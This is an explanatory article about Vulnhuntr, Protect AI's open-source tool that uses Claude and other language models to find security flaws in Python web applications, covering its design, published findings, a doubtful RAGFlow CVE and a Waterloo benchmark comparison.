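# Vulnhuntr, Protect AI's tool for finding Python vulnerabilities with language models

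## What Vulnhuntr is and the problem it was built to solve

Vulnhuntr is a free, open-source program that uses a large language model, normally Anthropic's Claude, to find security flaws in the source code of Python applications. The model reads part of the code, requests further parts, and writes a report on any flaw it finds. Dan McInerney and Marcello Salvati of the security company Protect AI wrote the program and released it in October 2024 at No Hat, a security conference in Italy. In the abstract of their talk, No Hat's *LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2024), they conceded that automatic discovery of vulnerabilities had so far had "extremely mixed results", and they promised to present several previously unknown flaws that Vulnhuntr had found. Within days the team had counted more than a dozen in popular Python projects, according to Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out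 Python Zero-Days* (2024). The README of Protect AI's *Vulnhuntr* describes these as the first previously unknown flaws that an AI discovered autonomously.

### Protect AI and huntr

AI specialists from Amazon and Oracle founded Protect AI, a Seattle-based company that sold software for securing machine-learning systems. Companies build these systems largely from open-source parts, and Protect AI was looking for vulnerabilities in those parts well before Vulnhuntr. Its researchers had found a critical flaw in MLflow, a widely used program for managing machine-learning projects, that could have given an attacker full access to a company's cloud account. In an announcement, Protect AI (2023) gave McInerney's title as Lead AI Threat Researcher.

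In August 2023 Protect AI bought huntr, a bug bounty platform, which pays outside researchers who report vulnerabilities. Adam Nygate had founded huntr in 2020 to cover open-source software in general. Protect AI narrowed it to software that affects AI systems.

Protect AI's ownership of huntr matters when weighing Vulnhuntr's results. Protect AI encouraged users to submit the tool's findings to huntr for a reward. huntr is also one of the organisations that can issue CVE records, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and in 2022 it was the fifth largest. Under its rules, huntr publishes a record once a maintainer of the affected software or a member of huntr's staff approves the report. A Vulnhuntr finding could therefore receive a CVE record with approval only from the company that made the tool.

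Protect AI is no longer an independent company. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, announced on April 28, 2025 that it had agreed to buy Protect AI (Palo Alto Networks, 2025), and it completed the purchase on July 22 (*Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle*, 2025).

### Zero-days, requests and call chains

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never meant to allow. Security researchers call it a zero-day while the maintainers do not know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. Researchers who find one usually tell the maintainers privately and wait before publishing, which is why an early copy of Vulnhuntr's README on Kali Linux Tutorials has "REDACTED" in place of four project names. Once the vulnerability is public, it normally gets a CVE record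 with a number that includes a year, such as CVE-2025-55149.

Vulnhuntr looks for flaws in programs that answer requests over a network. When someone opens a web page or submits a form, the browser sends a server a request containing values such as a search term, a file name or an account number. An attacker can skip the form and write the request by hand, with any values they choose. The program on the server passes each value from function to function (a function is a named piece of code that does one job) until one uses it to open a file, query a database or build the page that goes back to the browser. The sequence of functions a value passes through is the call chain.

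*Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) gives a small example. A server has a function, `get_file`, that takes a file name from the request, adds it to the path of a folder, and returns the contents of the file at that path. Instead of a document in that folder, an attacker can request `../../etc/passwd`. Each `../` means "go up one folder", so the path leads out of the intended folder and the server returns a sensitive system file. Every line of `get_file` works as its programmer expected, but no line checks the file name before the function opens the file.

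One way to find such a gap is to run the program and send it hostile requests. The other is static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Vulnhuntr uses static analysis. Its findings include a proof of concept, an input or short program meant to show that an attacker could exploit the flaw, but the model writes this without testing it on a live server.

### The seven classes

The tool covers seven classes of vulnerability, all of which an attacker can exploit from a distance:

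- Local file inclusion (LFI): the attacker makes the server read a file of the attacker's choosing from its own disk, as in the `get_file` example.
- Arbitrary file overwrite (AFO): the attacker chooses a file on the server and replaces its contents.
- Remote code execution (RCE): the attacker gets the server to run the attacker's own commands.
- Cross-site scripting (XSS): the server places the attacker's text in a web page, and the browser of whoever opens the page runs that text as code.
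- SQL injection (SQLi): text from a request becomes part of a command to the database, written in the language SQL, and changes what the command does.
- Server-side request forgery (SSRF): the attacker makes the server send a request to an address the attacker picked, which may be an internal machine that outsiders cannot reach.
- Insecure direct object reference (IDOR): the server hands over a record to anyone who supplies its number, without checking that the person has a right to it.

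Most of these occur when a value from a request reaches an operation without the checks it needed. Insecure direct object references are harder to trace to a line of code, because looking up a record by its number is normal and the fault is a missing permission check.

The list leaves out many vulnerability classes, such as open redirects, which let an attacker use a trusted site's link to send visitors somewhere else. Wang and colleagues found five open redirects when they searched popular Python web projects. The journalist Akshaya Asokan (2024) reported in *Researchers Debut AI Tool That Helps Detect Zero-Days* that, according to Protect AI's researchers, further prompts could extend the tool to more classes but would make runs longer.

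### What rule-based scanners miss

Programmers had automated the search for such flaws long before language models could read code. CodeQL, from GitHub, and Bandit, a free scanner for Python, convert source code into a structured form and compare it with patterns that security experts have written by hand. A rule about reading files might list sources (functions through which outside data enters a program) and sinks (functions where that data can do harm). The scanner flags the code if data can flow from a source to a sink without a recognised check. Both CodeQL and Bandit catch the flaw in `get_file`.

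Neither scanner catches CVE-2025-55149, which is the same flaw with a little more code around it. The server takes the path of a PDF from the request, checks that it begins with `/api/files/`, removes that prefix and appends the rest to a folder path. An attacker can pass the check by putting the `../` sequences after the prefix. The path then goes through a function called `review` to `to_markdown`, a function from the outside library pymupdf4llm that opens a PDF and extracts its text. The library has millions of installations a month, and a human reader can guess from the parameter name, `pdf_path`, that the function opens a file. But neither scanner lists it as a sink. Wang and colleagues describe a similar miss in CVE-2025-49126, a cross-site scripting flaw in which user input reaches `get_swagger_ui_html`, a function of the web framework FastAPI that produces a page and that the scanners'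 rules do not cover.

Missing rules also cause false alarms. To fix CVE-2025-6776, the developers added a call to `allowed_file`, a function that checks an uploaded file's name before the file is saved. CodeQL has no rule that treats this call as a safeguard, so it still flags the repaired code.

Protect AI emphasized a different weakness. In its README, the company says Vulnhuntr finds "complex, multi-step, security-bypassing vulnerabilities" far beyond the reach of traditional static analysis, which suggests that older tools cannot follow data from one file to another. That is a fair description of Bandit, which examines one file at a time, but too strong for CodeQL, which tracks data across functions and files. Even so, such tracking can fail in many ways in Python. The language does not require programmers to declare what kind of object a variable holds, so a scanner often cannot tell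 which function a call will run. ScoringEngine, one of the projects in the Waterloo tests, chooses which module to load from a configuration file, so a scanner cannot identify the module from the Python code alone. In another project, the web framework Django calls a method that the project's own code never calls directly. A tool that follows explicit calls, including the one Wang and colleagues built, cannot trace the chain of calls past that point.

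Wang and colleagues measured the recall of Bandit and CodeQL, meaning the share of real vulnerabilities that each scanner reports. On 80 flaws that developers had patched between 2016 and 2018, Bandit's recall was 84% and CodeQL's was 39%. On nine flaws from 2024 and 2025, Bandit found three (33%) and CodeQL found two (22%). Nine cases are very few, and the newer programs were also more complicated, but the drop is what one would expect if hand-written rules work for familiar patterns and lag behind new libraries. CodeQL already has nearly 500 rules. Broader rules would catch more flaws but also raise more false alarms, and developers who see enough false alarms stop reading them. Bandit, for example, flags every database command that a program builds by joining pieces of text, whether or not the command is safe.

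Getting a language model to write the missing rules had not proved easy either. Wang and colleagues cite an F1 score of 0.18 for model-written rules. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real.

### Why a model could not simply read everything

A language model doesn't need a list of sinks. It has seen the public libraries in training, and it can use names like `pdf_path` as clues, much as a programmer would. In Help Net Security's *Vulnhuntr*, a short article from August 2025, McInerney gave two reasons against pasting a whole codebase into the model and asking what was wrong with it. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was too small. And the more irrelevant code the model was given, the more likely it was "to miss real vulnerabilities or start hallucinating", meaning to invent things that were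 not in the code.

Qwen3, the model that Wang and colleagues ran, has a size limit of about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and a large application has far more code than that. But a bigger context window would not have removed McInerney's second difficulty. In *Hacking the Edges of Knowledge*, an account of the No Hat talk, the veteran security researcher Aitel (2024) singled out the advice to give the model small, relevant pieces of code and thought it important "even if you have a huge context window to play with", as users of Google's Gemini did. Protect AI evidently agreed. Its announcement, as paraphrased in Cyber Security News' *New AI Tool to Discover 0-Days at Large Scale*, predicted that selecting code would reduce errors even with an unlimited window.

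Part of the explanation is that models attend unevenly to long inputs. Studies reviewed by Wang and colleagues disagree about whether models give less weight to the middle of the text or to parts nearer the end, but in either case a missing check can fall in the code that gets little attention. Open-ended questions make the problem worse. A talk at Black Hat (2025), another security conference, distinguished between where in the code a flaw might be and what type of flaw it is, and argued that more options for either lead to more hallucinations. A request to find anything wrong anywhere in a large project limits neither the location nor the type.

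Splitting the code into equal pieces and submitting them one at a time makes each piece fit in the model's context window, but it separates the functions that together reveal a vulnerability. In CVE-2025-55149, the function that receives the request never opens a file, and `review`, which does, contains no sign that the path came from an untrusted user. A model that sees only one of these functions has little reason to flag it.

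Accounts differ on whether McInerney and Salvati used two other remedies that were popular in 2024. One was fine-tuning, which further trains a model on examples of vulnerable and repaired code. The other was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program adds passages that resemble the question to the prompt. Asokan wrote that the researchers had used both. According to Aitel, they warned their audience against relying on either, because fine-tuned models produced many false positives and retrieval was too imprecise to find the exact snippets an analysis needed. Aitel's account fits the released program better, because users supply a key to an ordinary commercial model and the program looks up functions by name.

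Some of these limits have since eased. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes finding a zero-day in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model and no scaffold, the code around a model that controls what it sees and what happens to its answers. In 2024 McInerney and Salvati could not count on a model to work without one. They needed a scaffold to pick the handful of functions on one call chain out of thousands, and Python's loose typing made that chain hard to compute in advance. They solved this by letting the model request the next function.

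## How Vulnhuntr follows user input through a program

Take an invented website where students read lecture notes. Its code sits in three files, shown here without their import lines:

```python
# routes.py
@app.route("/notes")
def show_note():
    name = request.args.get("name")
    return fetch_note(name)

# notes.py
def fetch_note(name):
    if not name.endswith(".txt"):
        return "Not a text file"
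    return load_text(name)

# storage.py
def load_text(name):
    path = os.path.join(NOTES_DIR, name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

`show_note` takes a file name from the request and passes it to `fetch_note`, which rejects any name that doesn't end in `.txt`. `load_text` then adds the name to the path of the notes folder and opens the file at that path. The code doesn't check that the path stays inside that folder, so a visitor could read text files elsewhere on the server. Finding this local file inclusion vulnerability requires reading more than one file, because the user input is in `routes.py` but the code that opens the file is in `storage.py`, which doesn't show that the name came from a user.

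The security blog *Not Only Security* (2024) published a Chinese-language walkthrough of Vulnhuntr's released source code that is detailed enough to follow a run on this website from one model call to the next.

### Choosing the files

Vulnhuntr starts by selecting files without the language model. It lists every Python file in the project, drops those whose path contains a string such as `/test`, `/docs` or `/example`, and searches the rest for text typical of programs that answer requests. The search patterns cover about two dozen frameworks and services, including Flask, Django, FastAPI and the main cloud platforms. `routes.py` matches because of the line `@app.route`. The other two files don't match, so they enter the analysis only if the model requests something from them. The released code makes this selection by pattern matching, although McInerney told Help Net Security that the model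 reads each file to see whether it handles remote input.

Vulnhuntr never starts from a file if its patterns don't cover the way that file receives requests. Its exclusions are also crude, and would drop a folder called `testimonials` along with the tests. More often, the search selects too many files. Claburn, in *Open source LLM tool primed to sniff out Python zero-days* (2024), quotes McInerney, the tool's developer, as saying that it often picks 10 to 20 files when one or two usually give the best results. McInerney generally found those one or two himself and pointed the tool at them. In a guide for bounty hunters, huntr recommends doing the same, for example by searching the project for `.route(`.

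### The README and the system prompt

The model first summarises the project's README, the introductory document that most open-source projects have. Vulnhuntr prompts it for a very short summary from a security researcher's point of view, covering what the software is for and which parts an outsider can reach over a network. One sentence would be enough for the notes website. If a project has no README, the summary stays blank.

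Vulnhuntr puts this summary into the system prompt, the instructions sent with every later call to the model. The rest of the system prompt describes the model as the world's foremost expert in Python security and lists the seven classes of vulnerability. It also instructs the model to track user input from remote sources to dangerous functions and to request any missing part of that chain.

### The first reading of a file

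The model now receives the whole of `routes.py` and looks for all seven classes at once. In the prompt, McInerney and Salvati ask it to be "generous and thorough" and to list a class even if a flaw is only possible, because it will read more code later.

The model's answer has six fields: a scratchpad for step-by-step reasoning, an analysis, a proof of concept, a confidence score, a list of suspected vulnerability types, and a list of code it needs to read next. For each piece of code it requests, the model gives the name of the function or class, the reason it needs the code, and the line of code where the name appears. In a sensible answer for `routes.py`, the model would list local file inclusion and request `fetch_note`. It might also list cross-site scripting, since the function sends text back to a browser.

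A mistake here is hard to recover from. If the score is 0 or the list of classes is empty, Vulnhuntr moves on to the next file, and any class the model leaves off the list isn't analyzed further in that run. The *Not Only Security* walkthrough suggests that checking a file for everything in one step would miss real flaws. It favors a separate check for each class and guesses that Protect AI wanted to save tokens. The instruction to be generous reduces the risk of missing flaws, and a false suspicion leads only to some extra model calls. But it also fills the first output with weak suspicions, and huntr tells users to treat that output only as a sign of where the tool is about to look.

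### The loop

For each suspected vulnerability class, Vulnhuntr runs a separate loop of up to seven rounds. In each round, the model receives the starting file again, along with a prompt written for that class. The prompt for local file inclusion lists functions that open files or build paths, mentions less obvious places to look, such as plugin loaders and log viewers, and gives examples of ways to get past common checks. Older scanners also use hand-written lists of dangerous functions, but Vulnhuntr's list serves as a set of hints, and the model can still flag a function that isn't on it.

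The first round starts almost from scratch. As the blogger Fetyloi (2025) explains in another Chinese analysis of the code, Vulnhuntr leaves out the analysis from the first reading because that reading covered every class and the loop concerns only one. It also ignores the first reading's requests for code, so the model has to request `fetch_note` again. From the second round on, Vulnhuntr looks up whatever the model requested in the round before and adds it to the prompt. On the notes website, a run that goes well looks like this:

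| Step | Code the model has | What it can tell | What it requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | `routes.py` | A user chooses a name, which goes to `fetch_note` | `fetch_note` |
| Round 1 | `routes.py` | The same | `fetch_note` |
| Round 2 | `routes.py`, `fetch_note` | The name must end in `.txt`; no check on the folder so far | `load_text` |
| Round 3 | `routes.py`, `fetch_note`, `load_text` | The name reaches `open` with no check on the folder | Nothing |

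The model can't judge the flaw until round 3, when it first reads `load_text`. If `load_text` had kept only the last part of the name before opening the file, the website would be safe, but the model would have read the same code in rounds 1 and 2. A confident verdict in either round would therefore be a guess. The run takes five model calls, including the README summary. If the model had also suspected cross-site scripting, Vulnhuntr would have started a second loop, again with only `routes.py`.

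The loop ends when the model requests no more code, or after round seven at the latest. It also ends at the second round that brings in no new code, which prevents the model from requesting the same function forever. The program doesn't check whether the entire call chain is complete, although Vulnhuntr's README says the process continues until it is.

The seven-round limit also restricts how far the tool can follow a value. Vulnhuntr adds code before rounds two to seven, so if the model requests one function at a time, it can see at most six functions beyond the starting file. It can see more by requesting a whole class, which includes all the class's functions. A file in which the model suspects all seven types of vulnerability could need 50 calls to the model, one for the first reading and 49 for the loops.

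Between rounds, Vulnhuntr keeps all the code it has found but only the latest analysis. In CVE-2025-49126, the cross-site scripting case that rule-based scanners also miss, Wang and colleagues observed the model first flag two functions, one vulnerable and one harmless. It then examined only the harmless one in the deeper analysis and concluded that neither was likely to be vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of code the model had to judge at once. The round 1 prompt may also have contributed, since it contains no record of which functions had looked suspicious.

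### How Jedi finds the code

When the model requests `fetch_note`, ordinary code has to find it. Vulnhuntr uses Jedi, a Python library that, according to Arch Linux's *python jedi.1*, typically serves as a plugin for code editors. Programmers use it to complete half-typed names and to jump from a name to its definition, which is the feature Vulnhuntr needs. Several functions in a large project may share a name, so Vulnhuntr gives its lookup routine both the name `fetch_note` and the line `return fetch_note(name)`. The routine uses the line to find where in the project the name occurs.

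Jedi is limited for this job, but Vulnhuntr needs little from it because it never has to work out the whole call chain in advance. Suppose `fetch_note` had called `store.load(name)`, and nothing in the code declared the type of `store`. The model could guess from the surrounding code that `store` is probably a `NoteStore` and request `NoteStore.load`. If the guess were wrong, Jedi might return the wrong function or none at all.

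Failed lookups can end the search before the chain is complete. Vulnhuntr treats a round in which Jedi finds nothing like one in which the model repeats an old request, and it stops after the second such round. Wildcard imports such as `from core.cmd import *`, which import everything from another file, have also crashed the lookup. Protect AI required users to install Python 3.10 specifically because of bugs in Jedi.

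The lookup covers only the project's own code. In the prompt, McInerney and Salvati tell the model not to request code from Python's standard library or third-party packages, and to rely instead on what it learned about them in training. That is enough for `open`, and often for a popular package, but for an obscure package the model has little information beyond the function's name.

### Why the prompts look as they do

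In their No Hat talk, McInerney and Salvati advised giving a model specific tasks and a fixed format for its answers. They wrapped each part of a Vulnhuntr prompt in XML tags, paired labels such as `<file_code>` and `</file_code>`, to separate the code under examination from the instructions and the previous analysis. This follows Anthropic's advice on writing prompts for Claude. McInerney told Claburn that the tool "performs by far the best using Claude" and that GPT-4o gave poorer results. But the prompts were written for Claude, and McInerney thought they would be easy to adapt to GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude was better at finding vulnerabilities.

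The model must answer in JSON, a text format in which each piece of data has a named field, so that Vulnhuntr can find the names it needs to look up, such as `fetch_note`. But models don't always produce valid JSON. Wang and colleagues made the tool's parser more tolerant and had it retry up to three times after a failure. The *Not Only Security* walkthrough describes an attempt to rebuild Vulnhuntr on Dify, a platform for building AI applications with little code. Its author gave up because the answers would not parse reliably.

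Formatting problems also held back open models, which users can run on their own computers. Protect AI included an experimental option for them but, according to the README, had no success getting them to structure their output correctly. This failure is little evidence of whether those models could recognise a flaw. Wang and colleagues later used an open model, Qwen3, with their more tolerant parser.

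McInerney told Help Net Security that using one prompt per vulnerability class reduced hallucinations and helped the model work out how to get past safeguards, but he gave no figures for either effect. The idea is plausible, since in round 3 of the example the model only has to decide whether a visitor can control which file `open` receives. However, Vulnhuntr has to send the same file again for each additional class.

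The loop also explains why McInerney and Salvati could do without fine-tuning and retrieval by similarity, which they had warned against in their talk. The line `return fetch_note(name)` already names the function to look up, whereas a search for similar text might return any function related to notes. Because the model isn't fine-tuned, a user can switch to a newer one by changing a setting.

### The report and its confidence score

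The last round of each loop produces the final report, with the same six fields as before. huntr suggests reading the scratchpad to find the mistake behind a wrong answer, and reading the analysis if the proof of concept doesn't work the first time. For the notes website, the proof of concept would be a request to `/notes` with a name that points outside the notes folder.

The confidence score runs from 0 to 10. In the description of the answer format, McInerney and Salvati define 10 as absolute certainty "because you have the entire user input to server output code path". A high score should therefore mean that the model has read the whole chain. It doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do. The prompt also sets a ceiling of 6 when the proof of concept does not start with input sent over a network. This fits the interpretation that Protect AI gives in the README:

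- Below 7, a vulnerability is unlikely.
- A score of 7 deserves investigation.
- At 8 or more, the finding is very likely to be valid.

These bands are the developers' rule of thumb. The model assigns the score, and no code in Vulnhuntr enforces the ceiling. Fetyloi ran the tool with a GPT model on a short test file that inserted user input into a database command. The model scored the flaw 9 on the first reading and 8 in the only round that followed, although it had received no new code in between. Both proofs of concept only set a variable to a malicious value and sent no network request, so under the tool's own rule neither score should have been above 6.

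Wang and colleagues describe a worse case. In the program affected by CVE-2025-55149, the model reported a flaw in a function called `serve_files`, with a confidence of 9, but the program has no such function. Testing the proof of concept might have exposed the error, but Vulnhuntr never runs the target program, so the score reflects only the model's reading of the code.

So users have to check the findings themselves. McInerney told Claburn that a proof of concept commonly needs a minor adjustment, which he considered obvious from the analysis. huntr is stricter, and in its guide it warns users in capital letters not to paste a finding scored 8 or 9 into a message to the maintainers, and tells them to run the project and demonstrate the flaw first. It also recommends running Vulnhuntr several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

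### Limits of the original and later versions

Protect AI's version reads only Python. Many web applications also contain JavaScript or TypeScript, and Jedi cannot follow a value that passes into that code. McInerney told Claburn that false positives were more likely in such projects, and huntr advises users to choose targets written almost entirely in Python.

The README also warns of "hefty bills", because the tool puts as much code as it can into the context window. Although Vulnhuntr is designed to select small pieces of code, its prompts keep growing because in every round it resends the starting file and everything it has collected.

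The security company Compass Security extended the tool to C#, Java and Go in its own version, described in the blog post *xvulnhuntr* (2025). For each new language, the company wrote a small program that takes the name of a function or class and returns its source code, as Jedi does for Python. According to Compass Security's *xvulnhuntr* README, the loop, the seven classes and the way scores are read did not change. The company also added tests that replay stored model answers, so that developers can work on the tool without paying for model calls or waiting for them. Hikaru Egashira rewrote the tool in Rust as *Vulnhuntrs*, which uses tree-sitter, a multi-language parser that McInerney and Salvati had suggested for extending Vulnhuntr to C and C++.

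A reader of the Compass Security post asked why the company had not offered its changes to Protect AI. Nicolo Fornari, the company's developer, replied that bug reports and proposed changes were piling up in the original repository with no response from its authors. By May 2026 SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the repository as inactive, with its last change about a year old. The repository had more than 2,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

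Someone who installs "vulnhuntr" today may get a fork, an independently developed copy, instead of Protect AI's program. Protect AI told users to install its program directly from GitHub. The "vulnhuntr" package on PyPI, the standard catalogue of Python software, now belongs to the fork, which is by a programmer with the username diaz3618. The fork's README for version 1.2.2 credits Protect AI as the original author and repeats its list of discovered vulnerabilities and its claim to the first zero-days found by an AI.

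The fork keeps the analysis loop, the seven classes and the score bands. Most of its additions make the tool easier to run. It can estimate the cost of a run beforehand, stop at a spending limit, resume an interrupted run, and export reports in five formats. It also works with Python 3.10 to 3.13 and connects to OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, some of them free.

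## What it reported and how it did in an independent test

### The published findings

Vulnhuntr's README lists flaws in eight open-source projects, all of them tools for building or using AI systems:

| Project | What it is for | Reported flaws |
|---|---|---|
| gpt_academic | Reading and writing academic papers with a language model | Local file inclusion, cross-site scripting |
| ComfyUI | Generating images | Cross-site scripting |
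| Langflow | Building AI applications from blocks on a screen | Remote code execution, insecure direct object reference |
| FastChat | Training and running chatbots | Server-side request forgery |
| RAGFlow | Answering questions from a collection of documents | Remote code execution |
| LLaVA | Chatting about images | Server-side request forgery |
| gpt-researcher | Writing research reports from web searches | Arbitrary file overwrite |
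| Letta | Building AI agents with long-term memory | Arbitrary file overwrite |

The list has no CVE numbers, severity scores or fixed versions. The RAGFlow flaw is CVE-2024-10131, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and the README describes it elsewhere as "now fixed". Asokan named the faulty function in FastChat, `get_api_provider_stream_iter`.

Counting each class once per project gives ten findings, fewer than the "more than a dozen" zero-days that Protect AI announced. The larger figure could still be right, since the README calls the list "just a sample" and one entry could cover several flaws, but the list doesn't prove it. The list also contains only successes, so it can't be used to calculate the tool's precision, which depends on how many of its reports were wrong. Cyber Security News repeated the claim that Vulnhuntr found the flaws in a few hours of runtime, which excludes the time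 people spent checking them.

Protect AI promised to reveal the four redacted names as the disclosure periods ended. In the early copy of the list on Kali Linux Tutorials, the redacted entries have the same vulnerability classes as the later entries for Langflow, LLaVA, gpt-researcher and Letta, except that one of the two file-overwrite entries also included an insecure direct object reference. The later list omits it without explanation.

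Maintainers had at least 45 days' notice before publication of an earlier batch of huntr reports, according to BeyondMachines' *Multiple flaws found in AI systems, at least 16 critical*. But for the RAGFlow flaw, huntr, which belonged to Protect AI, reserved the CVE number on October 18, 2024 and published the record about 13 hours later, including the names of the file, function and input. Protect AI published its own advisory on January 16, 2025, 90 days after the reservation, and still described the flaw as unpatched.

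### The RAGFlow record

RAGFlow needs a language model to answer questions. A logged-in user adds one by sending the provider's name to the function `add_llm`, which looks it up in a Python dictionary, a table of keys and values. MITRE's *Remote Code Execution in infiniflow/ragflow* (2024), the official CVE record, reports that a flaw in this lookup in version 0.11.0 could let an attacker send a name that makes the server run the attacker's code.

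A simplified version of the lookup shows why that is doubtful:

```python
ChatModel = {"OpenAI": OpenAIChat, "Mistral": MistralChat}
model = ChatModel[factory](api_key, model_name)
```

If `factory` is `"OpenAI"`, Python finds `OpenAIChat` and creates a model from it. If `factory` is text that looks like Python code, Python searches for that exact key, finds none, and raises a `KeyError` without running the text. The text would run only if the program passed it to a function such as `eval`, which treats text as code.

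The README includes Vulnhuntr's full report on RAGFlow as sample output. The model's proof of concept sends a Python expression as the provider's name, with an explanation that the expression would import a system module "when evaluated". The model doesn't identify any line that evaluates the expression, and its notes describe the dictionaries in the code as containing references to classes. It gave the finding a confidence score of 8, which means "very likely" valid by the README's rule of thumb.

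The CVE record repeats the model's analysis almost word for word, including the phrase "when used as an index to these model dictionaries". The model had written that an attacker "could potentially provide" a malicious value, but the record omits "potentially".

A copy of the file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, works like the simplified example. `add_llm` uses the provider's name to look up a class without checking the name first, and it never runs the name as code. This copy doesn't show what version 0.11.0 did, because it mentions GPUStack, which RAGFlow's developers added later, around January 2025. Code execution might also be possible another way, since `add_llm` passes the class a model name, an API key and a web address supplied by the user, and the class might handle one of them unsafely. The web address could also make the server contact an internal machine,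 although the feature is partly meant for connecting to a user's own model server. The record describes neither problem.

Protect AI's *RCE via /add_llm Endpoint* (2025) mentions a command that could test whether the attack works by making the server pause for 30 seconds. If the reply arrived 30 seconds late, the command had probably run. The advisory gives no result for such a test. It also lists no fixed version, which conflicts with the README's description of the vulnerability as "now fixed".

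The change history in CVEFeed's *Remote Code Execution in infiniflow/ragflow* (2024) shows that huntr first rated the attack as possible without a login and corrected this three days later, although Vulnhuntr's report had already noted that the function requires a login. The US standards agency NIST also scored the flaw 8.8, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that a proof of concept exists. Neither agency's entry mentions anyone running it.

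huntr has issued a much clearer record for another RAGFlow flaw. As OSV's *Remote Code Execution in infiniflow/ragflow* explains, a server inside version 0.12.0 accepted a key that anyone could read in the source code. It then loaded incoming data with `pickle`, a Python tool that can run code while it loads. The record explains each step and names 0.14.0 as the version with the fix.

Silence from RAGFlow's maintainers about CVE-2024-10131 would be weak evidence for or against the report. ZeroPath reported a different flaw to them in March 2026, got no answer to several emails, and wrote a patch itself after a month, according to its *Unpatched RAGFlow Vulnerability Allows Post-Auth RCE*.

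On this evidence, a logged-in user could choose which class RAGFlow created and supply its settings. Code execution is unproven, and very probably impossible by the route described in the record. The flaws reported in the other seven projects may well be real, but a CVE number from huntr would not be enough to confirm them.

### The Waterloo test

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published a comparison of Vulnhuntr, CodeQL and Bandit with their own tool, PySEType. They counted Vulnhuntr's false alarms as well as its successes. PySEType follows the paths a program can take from each entry point and sends a language model prompts of about 200 tokens each along the way.

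The main test used 80 known flaws from 27 projects. The flaws included cross-site scripting, SQL injection, path traversal (the kind of flaw in `get_file`) and command injection, in which user input becomes part of a command to the operating system. Each tool scanned the whole project as it was before and after the developers fixed the flaw. Wang and colleagues counted an alarm about the known flaw as correct before the fix and false after it, and ignored all other alarms. They counted Vulnhuntr's findings only if the confidence score was 7 or higher.

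A second test used nine flaws published between 2024 and September 2025, after the model's training data ended. Developers had patched five of them.

| Tool | Precision, 80 flaws | Recall, 80 flaws | F1, 80 flaws | Precision, 9 flaws | Recall, 9 flaws | F1, 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Bandit | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
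| Vulnhuntr | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| PySEType | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

On the 80 older flaws, Vulnhuntr had the lowest precision of the four tools. It found slightly more flaws than CodeQL but just over half as many as Bandit, which finished in about six seconds.

Vulnhuntr beat both scanners on the recent flaws, but the counts behind those scores are tiny. It found four of the nine flaws, one more than Bandit, and raised two false alarms, while each scanner raised one. More notably, Vulnhuntr's recall barely changed between the tests, unlike the scanners' recall. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not simply remembering flaws from its training data. It also fits the argument that a model doesn't need a list of sinks. But Vulnhuntr was unreliable on the recent flaws. It missed CVE-2025-49126 and invented `serve_files`, which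 it scored 9.

Wang and colleagues also ran PySEType on 103 popular projects and found 15 new flaws, nine of which developers had confirmed by the time of writing. CodeQL found nine of the 15, Bandit two and Vulnhuntr one. The comparison is unfair to Vulnhuntr. Five of the flaws were open redirects, a class it doesn't look for, so it could have found ten at most. And the list includes only flaws that PySEType found, so it leaves out any that only Vulnhuntr could detect.

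Vulnhuntr was slower than the scanners but still cheap. It took about four minutes per program on the older set and seven on the newer one, while each scanner took less than 20 seconds. Its estimated cost was 2.2 and 3.6 US cents, based on the prices of Qwen-Plus, a commercial model similar to the one the researchers ran. PySEType took 25 and 59 minutes, and cost 10 and 26 cents.

### How far to trust the comparison

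Wang and colleagues were testing Vulnhuntr as a rival to their own tool, PySEType, and they included only classes of flaw that PySEType covers. They did help Vulnhuntr by repairing its handling of badly formatted answers.

The choice of model matters more. Vulnhuntr almost certainly ran on Qwen3-32B, the open model that PySEType uses. Wang and colleagues don't state this, but they describe a single model running on their own hardware and estimate both tools' costs from it. McInerney and Salvati wrote their prompts for Claude and had reported poor results with open models, so the test gives little indication of how Vulnhuntr performs with Claude. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* tested Claude on 11 large Python applications, but through Anthropic's coding agent, which has a different scaffold from Vulnhuntr's.

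Some of the scanners' figures also look wrong. Wang and colleagues give CodeQL an accuracy of 0.83 on the older set, but its recall of 0.39 means that it correctly flagged only about 31 of the 80 flawed versions. Even if it had also passed every repaired version, it would have judged about 111 of the 160 versions correctly, an accuracy of 0.69. Bandit's accuracy doesn't fit its other scores either. Vulnhuntr's figures are consistent with one another to within rounding.

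A repaired version may also still be vulnerable, in which case an alarm about it is correct. Wang and colleagues treat the added call to `allowed_file` as a proper repair of CVE-2025-6776 in their main text, but in an appendix they say the developers only restricted the function to logged-in users and left the file path unchecked. If the appendix is right, CodeQL had good reason to keep flagging the code.

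Wang and colleagues blame Vulnhuntr's errors on having the model analyze large sections of code at once. The released program loads the whole starting file, as Protect AI told Asokan, although Protect AI had presented the use of small sections as one of the tool's strengths and Dark Reading reported that it avoids loading an entire file. Its prompts are long compared with PySEType's 200-token questions, though short compared with a full project.

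At 40 cents per million input tokens, the 2.2 cents for an average run pays for at most about 54,000 tokens across all its calls, so Vulnhuntr wasn't sending whole codebases to the model. Its prompts could still have been long enough to confuse Qwen3, and the two failures that Wang and colleagues describe are consistent with that. But PySEType also gives the model a checklist for each type of flaw and makes over a thousand calls for a typical popular project. To show that prompt length caused Vulnhuntr's errors, someone would have to run it with shorter prompts and change nothing else.

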